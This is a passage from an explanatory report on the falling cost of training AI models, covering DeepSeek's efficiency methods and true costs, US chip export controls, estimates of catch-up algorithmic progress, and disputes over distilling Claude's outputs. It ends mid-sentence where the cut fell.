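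The other difficulty is communication. The experts sit on different chips, so the system has to send each token's data to eight experts in each of 58 layers. Epoch AI calculated that this comes to about 10^20 bytes over the whole run. Sending that much data over the network between DeepSeek's servers would have taken 11 days. The results also have to come back, and the backward pass repeats both transfers, so communication could easily have taken longer than the 55 days of pre-training. DeepSeek's engineers sent each token to no more than four servers and wrote software that moved data while the chips were calculating.

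A second technique, compressed attention memory, reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. To produce each new token, a model uses all the earlier ones, and it stores a set of numbers for each to avoid recomputing them. In a long text, these numbers take up much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's models store a short compressed version and compute the rest from it, which shrinks this memory by up to 93.3 per cent, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The compression requires extra arithmetic and does little to make pre-training cheaper. It mainly helps when the model generates text, including the long practice answers in R1's reinforcement learning.

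The third saving came from less precise arithmetic. Developers usually store each number in 16 bits during training. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so the software has to rescale numbers to fit, and one very large value can push the others towards zero. DeepSeek rescaled them in small groups, typically of 128, so that an outlier affected only its own group. Nvidia's chips also lost accuracy, by nearly 2 per cent in one test, when they added up long lists of products, so the software regularly moved the running totals to more precise circuits. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of that from 16-bit training.

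These savings are less useful to a very small group than they sound. Josephson classifies DeepSeek's most important methods as ones that help only with a lot of compute. On a model with 165 million parameters, he and his colleagues combined three methods that help at any scale and saved a factor of about 3.5. They did not test a mixture-of-experts model, so their evidence about DeepSeek's methods comes from published papers.

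### What the price left out

DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that its figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes one part of a model to see how much it matters. DeepSeek has never published the total cost of this work. If final runs took up the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax or OpenAI, the $5.9 million would imply that DeepSeek spent $26 million to $61 million on research compute.

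The figure also excludes staff pay. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. At DeepSeek's rates, 150 junior researchers would cost $15 million to $30 million a year.

A rental price also leaves out the cost of owning the chips. DeepSeek has disclosed the hardware it used for particular jobs: 2,048 H800s for V3, 512 for R1, and an unstated number of older A100s for experiments with a smaller model. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. If that is right, V3's cluster used about 4 per cent of the chips. But DeepSeek does not publish its accounts, and the estimate could be badly wrong.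 Outside estimates for the V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. They probably differ partly because of disagreement about whether to count all the hardware or only the use of it.

The $5.6 million is therefore closer to what a well-informed imitator would pay than to what DeepSeek spent. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour, the chip-hours for both models would cost about $8 million. The imitator would still need good data. DeepSeek published its models' parameters but not its dataset, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquired its data. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages it used contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have benefited indirectly from OpenAI's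 spending.

### Ahead of the trend, or on it?

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and, speculatively, that o1, which OpenAI had first released four months earlier, took 4 × 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take more than two years, so R1 looks far ahead of the trend.

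The comparison is weak, however. The figure for o1 rests on the assumptions that OpenAI built the model from GPT-4o and spent little on post-training. Even if the figure is right, OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed. Epoch AI's best guess in early 2025 was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. Those companies did not publish their compute, so the public could not see how cheaply they could train a similar model.

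A comparison with GPT-4 covers a longer period and is somewhat firmer. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and V3, released 21 months later, took 3.4 × 10^24, about a sixth as much. Compute therefore fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, the same as the assumed trend. V3 was also a much better model than GPT-4, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen faster than this.

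DeepSeek may have been somewhat ahead of the trend when it released R1, but other developers reached similar efficiency within a year. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was trained with an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP and scored about the same as R1 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Three months later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which was trained with about as much compute as R1 and scored clearly higher.

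The price of using R1 added to the confusion. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

### The chip made for an export rule

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rules also covered supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips, as Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) explains. The chip restrictions applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply. It calculates about as fast as an H100, but its links to other chips in the same server are less than half as fast.

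Slow links between chips are a particular handicap for a mixture-of-experts model, and much of DeepSeek's engineering went into working around them. The original export rules had restricted link speed, which good software could partly make up for. A revision that took effect in November 2023 dropped the link-speed test and covered the H800. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s had arrived before then. US officials had suspected DeepSeek of also holding banned H100s, but the company has acknowledged only the H800s and the A100s.

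The export rules have since been tightened in some ways and loosened in others. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but since January 2026 officials have considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to *News and Updates* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls. The rule in the Federal Register limits a chip's sales to China to half of its sales to customers in the United States, and requires the buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and does not have the H800's slow links, so a Chinese developer with a licence can now buy a better chip than the one DeepSeek used for V3.

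A Chinese company needs a licence even if it has the chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement, which dates from 2023, was still in force. But data centres that had already received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

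### Smuggling, rented chips and Huawei

The best-known smuggling case in 2026 concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting some of its Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

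Megaspeed also rented computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies. This did not require smuggling, because the controls covered shipping chips but not using them over the internet. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences, because the department considers these countries likely routes for diversion. Companies with pending sales there have 90 days to get the licences, so the rule's effect will not be clear before 2027.

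The 2,048 chips used to train V3 fit into 256 servers, and a shipment of that size is easy to miss in a chip trade worth billions of dollars. A developer competing at the frontier needs hundreds of thousands of chips, which are harder to smuggle or rent unnoticed. Export controls therefore raise the cost of reaching the frontier more than the cost of matching an existing model. Because the controls target countries, a criminal group outside the restricted ones could still try to rent 2,048 chips, and would have to pass only the cloud company's own checks. The controls affect misuse by such groups mainly by slowing Chinese companies, which delays the release of the many models those companies give away.

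Some evidence suggests that the controls do slow them. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. It expected the gap in computing power to grow in the short run, as American companies build data centres with millions of chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, October 2026) said that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

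DeepSeek is turning to Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend chips already run its finished models, but training is harder. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that the team post-trained this newer model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips in June 2026. That was an advance, but post-training had taken only about 5 per cent of the chip-hours for V3 and R1. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main chip for training its V5 model in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Shan and Patel expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. If it succeeds, American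 export controls will have less influence on what DeepSeek can train, although they will still restrict the equipment Chinese factories need to make such chips.

DeepSeek's models have since become more expensive to train. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) reports that in September 2026 DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planning another with 8 trillion, and estimates that the smaller one needs 50 to 60 trillion tokens. If the same share of its parameters were active as in V3, training it on 50 trillion tokens would take 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much as V3. With V3's efficiency and assumed price, the final run would cost about $53 million. The true cost could be much lower, because a newer design may use a smaller share of its parameters for each token.

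## A study of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

DeepSeek-V3 took far less compute than GPT-4, but one pair of models is not enough to tell how fast compute needs fall in general. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) tries to measure the rate across dozens of models. Aaron Scher wrote it as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

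Scher measured catch-up progress, the factor by which compute requirements fall each year for matching an ability that models have already reached. Together with chip prices, this factor determines how fast the cost of matching that ability falls.

### A line through the cheapest models

Scher took his measure of ability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged a model's scores on ten tests. Epoch AI's database supplied the estimates of training compute. He chose score levels five points apart, from 5 to 65, and took three steps at each level:

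1. List every model that reached the score, in order of release.
2. Keep only the models that took less compute than every earlier model on the list.
3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line.

The slope of the line gives the rate. If the base-10 logarithm of compute falls by 1.2 a year, compute falls by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16.

| Score level | Models on the line | Period | Yearly factor |
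|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16 |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70 |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26 |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16 |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 |
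| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2 |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11 |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6 |

Only one of the two models that had reached 65 set a record for low compute, so there was no line to fit. The median of the twelve rates is 16, so the compute needed halves about every three months. Scher also calculated a mean of the slopes, weighting each level by how far he trusted it and giving no weight to levels of 50 and above. The result was a factor of 57, which he rounded to 60.

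The weighted mean depends heavily on the implausibly high result at level 45. Without that level, the same weights give about 25. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, on 17 February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. The difference arose because Grok 3 used a lot of compute for its score, not because training became ten times as efficient in a week. The line for level 45 covers less than seven months, so this high starting point makes it very steep. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, the line at level 50 implied a yearly factor above 10^16.

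He therefore adopted neither figure as his own estimate. Taking other research into account, he thought the compute needed for a given ability most likely fell by a factor of about 20 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor was between 2 and 200.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and scored higher. That elevenfold fall is equivalent to a factor of about 47 a year. Part of the newer model's advantage comes from reasoning at length before it answers. It generated about seven times as much text on the index's tests, and Scher estimated that running the tests cost $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. But the two models were already about equally able before post-training, so the saving in training compute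 did not come only from longer reasoning.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Progress at the frontier is a different quantity, the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods at a given amount of compute. It is hard to observe because researchers would have to know how well an old method would have worked with today's compute. They usually estimate this by training small models with the old method and extrapolating.

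Catching up can be faster for several reasons. Followers know from the leader's success that an ability is within reach, often learn how the leader achieved it, and can use the leader's model to generate training text. The first model to reach a score may also have used more compute than it needed, as Grok 3 seems to have done.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied both kinds of progress in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, to its compute, release period and developer. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance, but methods mattered much more for weaker models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15 per cent, corrected for guessing, fell by a factor of 50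 in roughly two years. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. These are yearly factors of very roughly 6 and 60.

The fiftyfold fall ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left to imitate the original. The compute estimate of 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens, so it leaves out the training of the larger model. This makes the estimate misleading as a measure of how good methods have become, though it is a fair measure of the compute needed by a follower who already has the larger model.

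### Slower estimates

The most widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress is much lower than Scher's. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from DeepMind's formula for loss and assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as enlarging the model and its dataset by fixed percentages. They fitted these percentages to the models' errors in predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), so it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

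This estimate covers only pre-training. Scher's scores also reflect post-training, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, so his rate should be higher even if pre-training progress has not sped up.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider measure of ability. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale and assumed that:

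ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in ability from extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

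A small change in k changes the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. Across all three Llama families, the plausible range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9. In an appendix, they also tried a method like Scher's. It gave factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but they considered it unreliable.

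They excluded models trained to imitate larger ones, because the larger model's compute also contributes to the result. Scher included them, since followers will normally use whatever models exist. His choice is better for judging how long the cost of training protects against misuse, because someone planning an attack has no reason to avoid help from existing models.

Anson Ho, who led both of those studies, gave a new personal estimate for Epoch AI in 2026. He put the yearly factor at about 10 for all training, including post-training, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. He described the evidence as shoddy, and published estimates for pre-training range from about 1.1 to 300. One of his examples is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU. The difference implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

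Others doubt even the moderate figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose author admits to having no experience of training language models, argues that Amodei probably counted some gains twice. When a company buys more chips, it may use a smaller share of their capacity until its engineers fix the connections between them. Treating that repair as a gain in efficiency counts it twice, once as better methods and again as extra compute. Apart from the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the essay puts improvements to the core learning method at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. It treats better data separately and gives no yearly figure for it.

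In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates to get a factor of 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He was asking whether AI could speed up its own development, so he focused mainly on the compute needed to run a model at a given score. His figure is therefore a loose guide to training costs.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
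|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models, without imitations of larger ones | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up, with help from existing models | 20 | 2–200 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | All training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly running a model | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

Most of the ranges overlap, and the estimates measure different things, so a factor of 3 for pre-training and a factor of 10 or more for catching up can both be right. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60.

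### Objections to Scher's estimate

In the comments on Scher's analysis, one critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drove the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, catching up with them would be easier than catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a single rate would describe neither case well.

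Scher removed both models and repeated the calculation. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44. Even without Grok 3, the line at level 45 implied a factor of about 3,000. The critic conceded that the result did not depend on the two models, but said the weighted mean had changed a lot for the removal of only two. The median is the safer of Scher's two figures because it did not change.

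Missing data cause a related problem. OpenAI's o1 is missing because Scher had no good estimate of its compute. It would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may well have used less compute than Grok 3. Starting the line with o1 would have made the slope gentler. The data also lack weak early models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 8.3 a few months before GPT-4 became the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. If GPT-3.5 Turbo took less compute than GPT-4, the line at level 5 starts too high.

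Errors in the compute estimates also tend to inflate the rate. Scher uses the model with the least compute at each score, so he is likely to pick models whose compute was underestimated. An early version of his analysis gave a factor of about 200 because of mistakes in the database, which he corrected by hand.

Developers may also tune models to do well on popular tests, and test questions can leak into training text, both of which make newer models look better than they are. Scher accepted these as important limitations. Anson Ho thinks they should make people only slightly more sceptical, since models that improve on tests usually improve at other tasks too. The concern is greater for misuse, because none of these studies checks whether a cheap new model can do a particular dangerous task as well as the expensive model whose test score it matches.

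Another objection is that reasoning models use less compute in training and more when they answer. Scher replied that answers are cheap compared with many attackers' budgets, and cited a paper in which language models produced working cyber exploits for about $24 each. The critic thought running costs would still matter for tasks at the limit of what models can do. Scher's argument is stronger than the critic's for an attacker who needs a few successes, but weaker for a spammer who needs millions of messages.

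Finally, developers differ greatly in skill, but the statistical method in the 2024 study treats all developers at a given date as equally good. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the calculation will attribute some of the gains from their skill to compute and underestimate progress in methods. If they are unusually wasteful, it will overestimate that progress. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study found.

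Mertens and colleagues estimated the differences between developers directly and found that some needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same MMLU-Pro score. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as them, which is odd given its reputation for efficiency. The comparison may partly reflect how well a developer's training data suit the test.

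These differences affect who can benefit from catch-up progress. Scher's lines run through the most efficient models in the world at each date. A group planning an attack would probably be less skilled than those models' developers and so would reach the same ability later.

### Savings that appear only in large training runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *Meek Models*, examines where the gains in pre-training came from. The researchers trained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most inventions saved less than half the compute, and they saved less in combination than separately. All the changes together, including the move from older designs to the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in the smallest runs. The 2024 study had estimated a factor of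 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Much of the gap comes from the transformer's growing advantage in larger runs. Before 2017, many language models used a design called an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes and found that the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The advantage grows because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases.

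The researchers extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP on the trend they used. At that scale, they estimated that the change of design reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, DeepMind's correction to the balance between model size and text by a further 3.7, and other improvements by about 2.6, for a combined factor of roughly 3,360. The first two account for nearly all of the saving the researchers could explain, and both give larger savings to developers with more compute. At 10^16 FLOP, all the progress since 2012 may amount to a factor of only 20, less than the gain from better chips over ten years.

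Measured progress per year therefore depends on the baseline and on how fast training runs grow. If nobody had invented anything after the transformer but developers had kept buying more chips, efficiency would still have risen every year relative to LSTMs, but not relative to the first transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the effect of growing scale using figures from an earlier version of the study. As training runs grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months, or rose by a factor of 3.3 a year. For a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, or rose by a factor of 1.9 a year, and almost all of that gain came from the transformer.

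Rich developers thus gain twice from a new method, because they start with more compute and the method multiplies it by a larger factor. Forethought suspects that the same holds for mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach and colleagues credited that design with a fixed factor of 2, but other papers have estimated factors of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20, with the saving growing as compute increases. Reinforcement learning may also work poorly on models below a certain size, since they may fail at nearly every task.

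The evidence comes from very small models, the largest with 29 million parameters. The estimate for 2023 extends the trend to runs at least ten thousand times as large, so a slight error in the slope would change the estimate a lot. The study also stops at 2023 and does not test better data, which may account for more of the savings than new designs do.

Scale-dependent savings protect less against misuse than they might seem to. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's training compute. That is far above the scale at which the transformer's advantage shrinks, so an attacker with $1 million would get most of the benefit, though someone with a single graphics card would not. A small group can also avoid the need for large-scale training by starting from a model that a rich developer has already trained.

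### A forecast that became impossible to check

Scher and his critic both made predictions that could have tested the rate. On 29 September 2025 DeepSeek had released V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9 on the index. Both forecast the least compute with which anyone would have reached 65 a year later:

| Forecaster | Central estimate (FLOP) | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
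| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Critic | about 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 |

The critic's forecast implies a nearly 13-fold fall in one year, so the two disagreed much less than they appeared to. The critic also said the forecast would overstate true catch-up progress, because it included gains from tuning to the tests.

The forecasts relied on a score of 65 keeping its meaning, but that meaning changed as Artificial Analysis revised its index. Version 4.0 introduced harder tests, and the best models' scores dropped from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tasks that a model carries out over many steps. On 6 August the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 63. On 4 September, less than four weeks before the deadline, the company added more private tests to prevent gaming.

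Artificial Analysis then re-scored only the newest models for version 5 of its index, so the new scores could not be compared directly with older results. Globaia, which had used the index to chart progress since 2023, switched to another measure for this reason. The version described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines nine evaluations.

To settle the forecasts, someone would have to run the ten old tests on the most efficient models of September 2026 and find out how much compute each model took. Until then, the episode is not evidence for or against Scher's rate. It does show why long-run estimates are so poor. Companies replace tests once the best models do well on them, which is also when models that took less compute start to catch up.

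### From $100 million to $1 million

These rates can be turned into a rough estimate of how long an expensive ability stays out of reach. If the cost falls by a steady factor each year, then:

years = ln(starting cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

Each year, the cost of training a model to a given ability falls by the factor for compute multiplied by the factor for hardware price-performance. *Meek Models* uses 1.4 for the hardware factor. The cost of a $100 million ability has to fall a hundredfold before an actor with $1 million can afford it.

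| Yearly factor for cost | Basis | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | The long-run fall in the cost of a GPT-2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | The 2024 estimate of 2.8, with cheaper chips | 3.3 |
| 10 | A compute factor of about 7, with cheaper chips | 2.0 |
| 28 | Scher's estimate of 20, with cheaper chips | 1.4 |

Anson Ho's estimate of 10 for compute rises to 14 when cheaper chips are included, which gives about 1.7 years. Scher's 80 per cent range of 2 to 200 gives from 4.5 years down to 10 months. In 4.5 years there is time to pass a law, fix vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines, but 10 months may not be enough even to test the model properly and agree on what is wrong.

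Chips do not always get cheaper as expected. If rents for all chips had risen as much as the H100's did between October 2025 and October 2026, Scher's 20-fold fall in compute would have meant only about a 12-fold fall in cost that year.

The table also gives the cost of a final training run by a team as skilled as the best. A team that needs ten times as much compute has to wait for costs to fall another tenfold. That takes two and a half years if costs fall by a factor of 2.5 a year, but only about eight months if they fall by a factor of 28 a year.

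## Claude and its imitators: training on a stronger model's outputs

One reason followers catch up so quickly is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer pays only for those outputs, because the teacher's developer has already paid for the experiments, expert-written data and reinforcement learning needed to produce good answers.

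In the original method, published in 2015, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. At each position in the text, training reduces:

loss = −Σ q × ln(p)

Here q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal all these numbers, so an outsider can train the student only to predict the teacher's finished text. That amounts to setting q to 1 for the token the teacher produced and 0 for all the others. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models, prefers to call this training on synthetic data in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

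Leading developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The controversy is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of Claude, which it does not sell in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, often with the help of resellers. They mainly wanted examples of programming, tool use and step-by-step reasoning.

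Anthropic based its accusation on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also has an interest in the accusation, since it competes with the three developers and used the announcement to argue for export controls.

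None of the three had issued a statement disputing the claims by the next day, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026). In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. An article in that newspaper, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who said the accusations were meant to hold back China's AI industry.

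The dispute then reached the US and Chinese governments. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The United States also threatened sanctions, Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported. Five days later, China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

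In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts the claim about Fable, arguing that the model probably came out too late to have affected K3.

In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave much higher figures than before for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. All the numbers below are minimums:

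| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No new figure |
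| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. It said Moonshot had sent the vast majority of these requests to Anthropic's Opus models, not Fable. It also said SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors.

That same month, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures how much China's AI industry depends on distillation.

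The volumes are large enough to matter. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens by February. A comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but the September figure for DeepSeek is 80 times as high. On his assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens. But more text doesn't always help, and researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly makes a student model worse.

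### R1's smaller students

DeepSeek provided some of the best public evidence of what distillation can do, using R1 as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a set of 804,745 training examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct solutions.

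DeepSeek then trained several of Alibaba's free Qwen2.5 models on the examples. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), this worked better than applying R1's reinforcement learning directly to a small model. Epoch AI compared the results on three tests: AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition; MATH, a collection of mostly easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

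| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scores 10 points lower than the largest on MATH, 28 lower on GPQA and 44 lower on AIME. GPQA questions have four answer choices, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The smallest student kept only about a fifth of R1's advantage over guessing, while the largest kept four-fifths. Small models probably do badly on GPQA partly because they have less room to store specialist knowledge. Advice on a biology experiment also depends on such knowledge, so a high MATH score is weak evidence that a small model could give it.

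The students were very cheap to train. By the usual compute rule, one pass through the examples with the 32-billion-parameter model takes:

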